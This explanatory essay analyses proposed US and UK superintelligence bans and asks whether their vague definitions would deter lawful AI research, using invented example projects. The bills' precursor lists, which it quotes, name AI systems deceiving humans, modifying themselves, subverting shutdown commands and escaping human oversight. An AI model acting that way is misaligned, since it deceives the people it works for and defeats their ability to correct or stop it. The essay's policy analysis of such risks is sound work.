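# Would a vaguely worded ban on superintelligence deter beneficial AI work?

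## What is a superintelligence ban, and what is a chilling effect?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition on developing such AI, permanently or until stated conditions are met. Campaigners joined in calling for a ban in October 2025, and in September 2026 legislators introduced bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Critics object that nobody can say precisely what the ban would cover. They expect a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful work because they fear the law might apply to them.

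### The 2025 statement

The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be kept safe and under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including leading computer scientists and Prince Harry.

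The sentence sets no limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), no list of forbidden capabilities, and no test that a laboratory could run to learn whether the ban covers its system. The conditions for lifting the ban are also undefined. Nobody has the job of declaring a scientific consensus, and public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of favourable polls. In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is some evidence that buy-in was missing in 2025, but how much support would be enough, and in which countries, remains undefined.

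Even signatories read the sentence differently. Mary-Anne Williams, a management professor at UNSW Sydney who has worked in AI for three decades, wrote in Asia Times that she had signed a call for "superintelligence research to stop". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, described the same text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A university researcher who relied on Williams's description might well worry about a project that would be unaffected under Russell's.

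Loose wording matters little in a petition, which creates no offence, but it becomes a legal problem when legislators attach penalties to it.

### From petition to bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The British government declined to back the bill, which it did not consider the "right approach", though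 ministers were exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government again declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. It probably did not take place, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a forthcoming debate as the first of its kind. In the United States, Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November midterms (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). Sanders's bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee on 2 December, when he declared AI a national emergency in a speech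 with no legal force. He plans to bring the bill back in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Private members' bills rarely pass in the UK, and Burnham has since turned to an international agreement on four "guardrails". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them, and none is a prohibition. A Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Anyone who drops a project today because of a ban is therefore acting on a forecast of what the law will be. Regulatory uncertainty about whether a rule will be adopted, or what it will cover, can affect decisions long before a statute exists.

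### Three meanings of one word

The proposals use "superintelligence" in at least three senses, and an AI system can satisfy one while failing another.

The paragraph of context above the Future of Life Institute's statement uses "superintelligence" in its most demanding sense, describing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A model that beat every living mathematician and programmer but handled difficult negotiations worse than a competent adult would arguably not qualify.

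The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The word "most" matters because it requires counting tasks, and the count depends on who lists them and how finely they divide them, since legal drafting could be one task or forty.

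Sanders and Casar's definition, as Common Dreams quotes it, also uses "most", covering an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It drops the comparison with "all humans", which leaves open whether the AI must exceed an average adult or the best specialist in each field. If the standard is the average adult, the ban could come close to covering products already on sale. On the day that Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks. Brockman has reasons to praise his company's product, and his remark doesn't settle what the bill would cover, but a lawyer advising an investor would have to take seriously the possibility that it covers models like Astra.

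The third sense concerns power over governments and requires no comparison with human test scores. The US definition has a second branch, which covers any AI with the capability to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". Sobel's bill uses only this approach. According to Mondaq, it defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the security of the UK. That could include a specialised hacking system with no ability in medicine, law or literature. Sobel has also argued for an amendment with a narrower definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". On its face, this definition requires all three abilities at once, so it would exclude much of what might fit the bill's definition.

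Sponsors have also described the target more loosely in public. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office has spoken of banning systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which would make the scope depend on the state of safety engineering as well as on what a model can do. The same model could be illegal one year and legal the next if somebody found a reliable way to control it. An early description quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* added systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", which a fairly modest program could have. People outside the law usually learn about a bill from the press release, even though loose wording there does not change the statute.

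Careful drafting alone would not solve this problem. Computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. A regulator enforcing a ban would therefore have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable, and there is no agreed scientific threshold for this. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that peers in the House of Lords heard in January 2026 that both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence were still being debated.

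President Trump gave the word another meaning in September 2026, when he announced at the UN General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) refers to a federal body whose name now includes the new label, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Used this way, the term covers even ordinary AI such as a spam filter. A court would apply the definition in the statute, so the direct legal effect should be small. Misunderstanding is a greater risk, for example if a small business reads in a federal document that its scheduling software is "super intelligence" and in a newspaper that Congress wants superintelligence banned.

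### What counts as chilling

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law, where judges have worried that a vague statute will silence speakers whom the state has no power to punish. In AI research and business, a chilling effect likewise occurs when people drop a lawful activity because they fear the law. People arguing about a superintelligence ban often count other losses as chilling, even when the activity is unlawful or is dropped for another reason.

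A ban would stop some work on purpose. A company trying to build a system better than all humans at most tasks would have to stop, and its shareholders would lose money. The US bill also contains a pause on advanced AI, which it defines by a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt with further training) a covered system. If a hospital group had to stop fine-tuning such a model to read scans, patients might lose something valuable, and the bill's supporters ought to justify that loss. But this would not be a chilling effect, because the hospital group would be obeying the law as its sponsors intended.

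Other work could fall within the wording by accident. A security firm might train a model to find faults in power station software so that the operators can repair them. An attacker could use the same model to shut the stations down, so it may be "capable" of serious damage to national security. If so, the firm's lawyers would be right to stop the project, and the solution would be a better definition. But the drafters' intention is sometimes unclear. Those who fear AI cyberattacks, for example, may want that model covered.

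A chilling effect, in the strict sense, deters work that a ban's wording doesn't cover. For example, a university group might train small models to predict the shapes of proteins, which no sensible reading of either bill would forbid. Its research office could still see a new AI offence with a prison sentence and advise the group to wait. Amending the definition might not help, because the office didn't base its advice on a close reading of it. Spillover here means any effect on work outside a ban's intended target, whether through the wording or through fear.

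These distinctions affect what counts as evidence of a chilling effect. If investment in AI fell by a third after a ban, much of the fall might be money leaving the companies that the ban was meant to stop. To show a chilling effect, a critic would need to find money leaving firms that the ban left free to operate. Even a cancelled project at one of those firms might not be a chilling effect. A software company that builds on a frontier model might cancel an upgrade because the ban had stopped its supplier, rather than because it was afraid of breaking the law.

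### The objection

The worry is mainly about investors, academic researchers and ordinary product developers. Investors commit money years before a product exists and can move it to another industry if the legal position looks uncertain. Academic researchers depend on universities and funders, whose administrators would share the blame for an offence but gain little from a discovery. Product developers often build on models that other companies trained. They may not know how much compute went into those models or what the models can do, and few small firms have a lawyer who could find out.

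Critics of a vague ban argue that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Under a ban based on capability, they would have to judge whether a project is legal before knowing the fact that decides it. Under the US bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for certain reckless breaches, and recklessness can include running a serious risk without meaning to cause harm. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also describes a "corporate death penalty" for entities. Anyone who decides whether to fund, approve or launch a project would bear the legal risk personally, while most of the benefit of a new drug or a cheaper diagnosis would go to other people. Because nobody could tell exactly where the legal limit lies, a cautious decision-maker would also avoid lawful projects that might be near it. Much of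 that loss would go unrecorded, because nobody counts the grant applications that researchers do not write. The critics' strongest argument is that the ban might do this damage without stopping a determined or well-hidden developer of superintelligence, who has already accepted the risk.

Campaigners answer that they do not oppose useful AI. In its release, the Future of Life Institute favours controllable tools for health, energy and education, and Williams argues that medical breakthroughs and personalised teaching do not require superintelligence. This is a fair account of their aims, and a definition that followed it closely would not cover most AI work. It does less to answer the worry about how nervous funders and administrators would behave, because they would be reading a criminal statute rather than the campaigners' intentions.

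The objection depends on a protein laboratory or the maker of a booking app believing that its work is close to what the ban covers. Neither has much reason to believe this if superintelligence is defined as outperforming humans in most domains. But the bills also cover more than superintelligence itself. Sobel's would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", and the US bill would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. A laboratory far from building superintelligence could be much closer to building one of those.

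## What would the proposed laws forbid, and which useful work could they catch?

Most of the useful work at risk falls under the two bills' rules on precursors, meaning the capabilities, resources and research aims that could lead to superintelligence. A protein laboratory has more reason to worry about the passages on weapons, hacking and automated research than about either definition of superintelligence.

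### How the US definition changed

Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September, ahead of the legal text. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. They had tightened the wording by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. Their press release that day, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

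The difference matters for products already on sale. A chatbot that translates, writes software, summarises contracts and answers exam questions about as well as a competent adult arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. It does not exceed human performance across most domains, at least when compared with people who work in them. The phrase about modification would have made developers responsible for whatever customers might add to a model after its release. The later press release omits that phrase, as does Stan's (2026) description of the introduced text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

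The later release also dropped "undermining" from the part of the definition about power over governments. The first summary had covered the disempowerment of humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, and a propaganda tool could arguably undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

Some news reports paraphrased the definition more loosely, leaving out the word "most". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains". Taken literally, the Associated Press wording covers a chess program, so a university administrator who relied on it would be worrying about a broader ban than anyone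 has proposed.

An earlier Senate bill defines superintelligence differently. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance. According to a summary on the website CongressDocket, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. If a system must have both, the definition would exclude a model that answers hard questions brilliantly but stops after each answer. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold for an "advanced" system is 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the figure in Sanders's bill.

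### The six precursor traits

The US ban on precursors would be much broader than the ban on superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the developer's organisation.

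The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Schlangen identifies a second, getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more: the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which is among the banned abilities listed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

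Even simple software could have some of these traits. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and many systems modify their own functions as they learn from new data. A judge could exclude such programs by reading each trait together with the phrase "could lead to", since bluffing at cards does not lead to superintelligence. But if any listed trait automatically counts as a precursor, the phrase would not exclude them. And if the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that other traits also count.

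Journalists differ on how strict this rule is. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats the ability to self-modify as a warning sign, which suggests monitoring. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with that ability, as does Schlangen's account of the bill's text.

Schlangen's account also includes no minimum amount of training compute for the precursor ban. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls the 10^25 figure a "hard computational ceiling" that separates covered systems from everything below it, but that ceiling applies only to the pause. Casar similarly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his excitement about "medical breakthroughs". He is right about the pause, but a small model with a listed trait could still be illegal, however little compute its developers used.

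### Does "automate" cover models already in use?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. He bases this on the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which he quotes accurately. In it, they state that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right about the models, and the bill uses "automate" in the same sense as the release, those companies already have systems the bill would forbid.

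However, a press release does not determine what a statute means, and "automate" can mean more than one thing. A coding assistant automates one step of AI research when it writes a test for a new program. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, which a court could take to mean most or all of the work, from choosing a question to judging the result. Casar's description in the release, of AI developing new AI "instead of humans", fits this narrower reading. But the trait also includes greatly accelerating research, which a tool can do while helping human researchers, so a company could not escape the ban merely by showing that people remained in charge.

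METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI made progress more than 50% faster than the earlier rate.

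Many people would call that a great acceleration, but the estimate does not settle the legal question. It covers well-specified tasks, while AI research also involves choosing problems, waiting for scarce computers and interpreting ambiguous results. It also measures the progress of a company in which people and several models work together, whereas the bill describes a trait of a single system, so a prosecutor could not use METR's figure to show which of Anthropic's models had acquired that trait, or when. Schlangen accepts that "greatly" is debatable and bases his argument on "automate".

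His charge is therefore plausible but not certain. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* makes the milder claim that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". Both could be right, because a simple customer-service bot may have none of the traits while a leading general model has several.

The word "capacity" extends the problem beyond AI companies. A hospital may use a frontier model only to draft letters, but the model has the same capacity for AI research there as it does at an AI company.

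### The US pause and penalties

The pause on advanced AI, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, is easier to apply. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan reports. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

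Most laboratories come nowhere near 10^25 operations. An AI chip that sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take roughly 800 years to reach that total, so a university with a hundred such chips would need about eight years. A group that trains its own models from scratch can do this calculation before it begins and would rarely need a lawyer to interpret the result.

The penalties make legal advice necessary, because a reckless breach could be enough for the 20-year maximum sentence. Tom's Guide reports that the people at risk are certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals", who could also face fines. If that is right, an executive who approves a project would be at greater risk than a junior engineer who works on it, and an independent researcher could be at as much risk as the executive. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual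 property and other assets. The department could also order a dangerous system's owners to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it.

Recklessness is a demanding standard for developers when a law forbids a trait that may appear unplanned. A company might train a model to write better software and then find that it can also break into computers. Prosecutors would ask whether the managers ran a serious risk of producing that ability. Any manager who follows the field knows that the two skills tend to improve together, and that knowledge could count as evidence of recklessness.

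### The UK definition and its precursors

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the campaign group ControlAI's draft of the measure that Sobel presented. Section numbers here refer to this draft, and Parliament's printed version may differ in detail.

The draft first defines an AI system very broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Almost every machine learning product would qualify. Section 3 then defines superintelligence by the harm a system can do. The system must be able to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities as they carry out their functions. The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

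The requirement about authorities makes the definition narrower than Mondaq's summary suggests, because the summary mentions only the damage. A hacking system that could black out a city would not be superintelligence under section 3 unless the damage resulted from its power to defeat one of the four authorities. The definition is still loose, because it does not say how likely the damage must be or require the system to act alone. Software that helped a hostile army evade British forces might therefore qualify without being especially intelligent.

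As in the US bill, the rules on precursors reach further. The draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. The main resource is compute, which suppliers would have to monitor, with a duty to report suspicious customers. Section 5 names four skills, in each of which the AI must be able to act independently:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
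- obtaining enough money to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources
- designing, producing or procuring high-risk technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

A system is independent if people have no meaningful direction or control over the material steps. This condition protects much useful work, because a tool that a scientist directs at every important step is not independent.

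Section 6 defines an accelerant as a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names only one, automated AI research, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research "with material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The research covered includes generating hypotheses, designing experiments, creating training data and designing specialised chips, so a chip company that lets AI software revise its circuit layouts overnight might need an engineer to approve each stage.

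A skill or accelerant has legal effect only after the Home Secretary specifies it in regulations. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the draft contains no deadline for those regulations. Firms could therefore spend months under a criminal statute without knowing the final wording of its most important lists. The Home Secretary could later add more skills and accelerants with Parliament's approval.

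### UK offences and defences

Section 7 of the draft bill makes it an offence to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitation includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill and work on an accelerant, even if the person has no interest in superintelligence. A developer could therefore commit the bill's main offence while building a specialised tool.

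Individuals would face up to life imprisonment. An organisation could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a university with an annual income of £1 billion, the maximum would be £100 million. After a conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, datasets and research records, and normally their destruction. A research group could lose years of data along with the offending model.

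Under section 7(3), researchers charged with intentional development or facilitation could not defend themselves by arguing that they meant to produce benefits "of any kind", that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an adjunct to research for another purpose. The drafters presumably feared that every AI company would claim to be curing cancer, but the section also denies that defence to researchers who are trying to cure it.

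To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. Under section 8(2), the court would presume that risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. But prosecutors would also have to show that the person ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. A developer who tested carefully and stopped at the first warning would have a good answer to the charge.

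Section 22 adds a defence for individuals who can prove that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This would help an engineer whose employer misled her about a project. It is less useful to an engineer who read the Act, worried about the project and carried on after taking advice, because she would struggle to prove that she could not have known.

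The draft contains substantial protections against excessive regulation. Under section 13, the Home Secretary must prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering training data. Section 13(6) requires the minister to publish evidence that the precautions go no further than the threats justify, and section 13(8) requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. A small laboratory could rely on these duties to resist an expensive testing regime. But these duties do not limit the offences in section 7 or the separate offence of working on an accelerant in section 14, which carries the same penalties, including a possible life sentence.

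Section 13 also requires the precautions to cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but could transfer to a precursor skill. General programming ability is an obvious candidate, since a better programmer is usually a better hacker. Ministers could keep such precautions light, but developers cannot know how strict they will be until the regulations appear.

Two enforcement powers could interrupt work that breaks no rule. A suspension notice requires only a reasonable belief that someone is likely to breach the Act and that the activity could contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no limit on how long the notice can last. Section 29 also allows the minister to issue an emergency direction even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. The direction lasts up to six months and can be renewed. Before issuing one, the minister must consider its effect on lawful activities and whether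 a milder measure would be adequate.

The draft also needs ordinary legal revision. Section 20 sets a fine for an offence "under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) creates no offence. The offence of ignoring the prescribed precautions is in section 13(9). This is easy to fix, but until then a compliance officer would struggle to say what penalty applies.

### Five projects under both bills

The table shows how the wording might apply to five invented projects if the UK regulations follow the draft closely. It does not cover whether a court would uphold such wording.

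| Project | US bill | US provision | UK bill | UK provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University protein-design model | Unclear | Precursor trait: weapons "uplift" | Not covered by the main offences | Section 5: the skill must be independent |
| Hospital product built on a rented frontier model | Unclear | Precursor ban: "possess" and "deploy"; pause if the hospital fine-tunes | Not covered | Section 7(2): no work on a skill or accelerant |
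| Interpretability group whose AI agents run experiments | Unclear, but probably covered | Precursor trait: "automate or greatly accelerate" | Covered unless a person approves each stage | Sections 6, 7(2)(b) and 14 |
| Security firm's vulnerability finder | Covered if it can break into systems | Precursor trait: hacking | Covered if it can break in unaided; otherwise unclear | Sections 5(3)(a), 7(2)(a) and 13(4)(c) |
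| Frontier company's next general model | Covered | Pause at 10^25; several precursor traits | Covered | Section 13(1); sections 7(1)(b) and 8(2) if a skill improves |

The British proposal is less likely than the American one to catch the protein laboratory. Predicting the shapes of natural proteins is unlikely to worry anyone, but a model that designs new ones for medicines might also help someone improve a toxin such as ricin, which is a protein. An American prosecutor could call that "uplift", and Roll Call's description of the trait includes no minimum amount. The corresponding skill in the British proposal is the ability to design weapons independently. A model that proposes molecules while scientists choose the target, select the candidates and run the tests does not have that ability. The British precautions might still require the laboratory to screen its training data, but only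 in proportion to the risk.

Suppose the hospital pays a supplier for online access to a frontier model and uses it to draft discharge letters. The hospital probably does not "possess" the model, which stays on the supplier's computers. But it may well "deploy" it, since the US ban includes internal use and the model may be able to automate AI research, even though no doctor would ask it to. The hospital is safe under the UK draft because drafting letters doesn't improve any precursor skill. In both countries, it could still lose the product if the supplier had to withdraw the model, which legal advice to the hospital could not prevent.

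Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI models to learn why they behave as they do, and many hope to make AI safer. Suppose one group uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to choose and run experiments overnight. This is automated AI research in the ordinary sense, even if it doesn't automate the whole "process" in the US bill. The group could comply with the UK draft by having a person approve each material stage in advance, but it would lose some of the speed that made the agents useful and would have to guess what counts as a material stage. It could argue that it wants to understand models, not automate research, but under section 7(3) a good purpose is no defence to intentional facilitation. This is awkward for the sponsors, who want developers to be able to control AI before they build more of it.

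The security firm is in the most difficult position. Its tool looks for faults in clients' software and proves they are real by breaking into a test copy. The clients consent, but the tool could do the same to a stranger's system, and both bills cover what a system can do. The firm's work is meant to improve the tool, so the UK offence of facilitation fits closely, and the defensive aim is no excuse. The firm could redesign the tool to only report suspected faults and have a human test them. This would weaken the case under section 5, though the minister's precautions might still apply because finding faults is so close to exploiting them.

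Both bills are meant to cover the frontier company's next model. The US bill does so through the compute threshold. Under the UK bill, the company would have to follow the prescribed precautions in any case. If the model turned out to be much better at hacking, the court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, and the verdict would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have continued.

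These cases also help test a broader complaint from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding on 3 September, when the sponsors had published only their summary. His description is too broad for the bill they later introduced, which would not restrict a system that is below the compute threshold, has none of the six traits and is not superintelligent. But the pause would certainly delay more capable general models, and the hospital would have to wait for better ones.

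Castro mainly objects to that intended delay, which clearer drafting would not remove. Unclear wording is a larger part of the problem for the protein laboratory and the interpretability group, since one added condition could change whether the law would catch either group's work. For the protein laboratory, the UK draft already includes that condition by requiring that a dangerous skill be independent.

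## Is the vagueness deliberate, and does it help?

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, said the vagueness of the 2025 statement was "very deliberate". He was debating Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, a few weeks after the statement's release. The moderator, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark said many people had asked him why he hadn't written something concrete enough to turn into a law. He called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature" because, he argued, broad public agreement has to come first to create the political will for experts to settle the details.

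Tegmark gave this explanation after Ball and others had attacked the wording, so it may be partly a rationalisation. But the brevity, at least, was deliberate from the start. The Future of Life Institute introduced the text as a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that others know it too. A scientist who has kept her doubts private may speak up once she sees that her colleagues share them, and a short text is enough to show her that. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, did not discuss the wording in his comment at the launch, so the claim of deliberate vagueness rests mainly on Tegmark's account.

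### How a short text gathers support

One argument for leaving things out is that a statement naming only the outcome can keep the support of people who want it for incompatible reasons. Tegmark told Ball that he had met many such people among the first signatories. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, feared that workers whom AI had made obsolete would depend on handouts. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some objected to atheists building a new god. Including a theological argument would have lost most of the scientists.

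The same reasoning applies to details, because signatories would probably disagree about which systems to ban, for how long and under whose authority, and every answer would give somebody a reason to refuse. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, who campaigns against superintelligence, would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". Each new name makes the next one easier to get. A Republican who sees Bannon on the list, or a Democrat who sees Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, has less to fear from their own side for signing.

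The organisers did attract a broad group. Besides Bannon and Rice, the signatories include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

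Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described this kind of bargain in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that a particular protester should go free. Deciding the case without resolving their philosophical disagreement saves time and lets the losing side keep its principles. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle, like those in many constitutions, but disagree about what it requires in practice.

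Supporters of the superintelligence statement have not agreed on why to ban superintelligence or on what the ban would cover. Sunstein's defence of the judges applies only to the disagreement about why. The protester knows that he is free, but a laboratory cannot tell from the statement whether the ban would allow its next model.

Diplomats call useful imprecision "constructive ambiguity", a term often associated with Henry Kissinger. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 committed Northern Ireland's parties to use any influence they had to bring about paramilitary disarmament, but did not make disarmament a clear condition of holding office. Both sides could sign, and the peace largely held, but the argument over weapons repeatedly brought down the power-sharing government before the IRA finished disarming in 2005. UN Security Council Resolution 242 had a worse outcome. In 1967 it called for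 Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments still dispute whether that means all of them.

A similar approach might work for a treaty on superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that all governments could "in principle" agree on a prohibition, since none wants a technology that would take away its sovereignty. Negotiators who disagree about an ambiguous treaty can return to the table, but a protein researcher who faces an ambiguous criminal law had no part in negotiating it and can't renegotiate it.

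It is harder to show that vagueness was necessary. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed a much more precise request from the Future of Life Institute for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, without demanding any particular law. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists researchers from both companies among the supporters of the 2025 text, but neither chief executive. Keeping that text short was not enough to persuade them to endorse a ban.

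Precision may have caused a different problem for the 2023 pause letter. Zvi writes that critics have used the letter for years to suggest that anyone who worries about advanced AI must want to halt it immediately. A campaign that names a threshold may have to keep defending it after the technology has moved on.

### A statement is not a statute

Supporters also reply that critics are judging a petition as if it were a law. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague declarations of values, arguing that people can first establish that they care and then work out a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the statement because he saw it as common sense, but acknowledged that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not wait for a definition of "child" or "labour".

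American history partly supports him. Reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904, and the federal law that lasted, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, set minimum ages and made exceptions for farm work and child actors. People didn't need those details to see that small children should not work in coal mines. But the reformers had an easier drafting task than supporters of a superintelligence ban, because inspectors can check a child's age. Ball replied with a similar point, that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement.

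The two bills now offer a more direct test. Some of the drafting went as Tegmark had hoped. The US sponsors tightened their definition within three weeks of announcing it, and in Britain ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* credits "top Parliamentary lawyers" with helping the group prepare a draft bill. The British draft also sets out who would enforce the law and how, in far more detail than any petition could.

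However, the drafters also changed what the signatories had asked for. The statement would allow superintelligence once there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The US bill would ban it "permanently", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and would also pause other advanced AI, which the statement does not call for. Zvi, who signed the statement, had written that it was not a call to pause and that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years.

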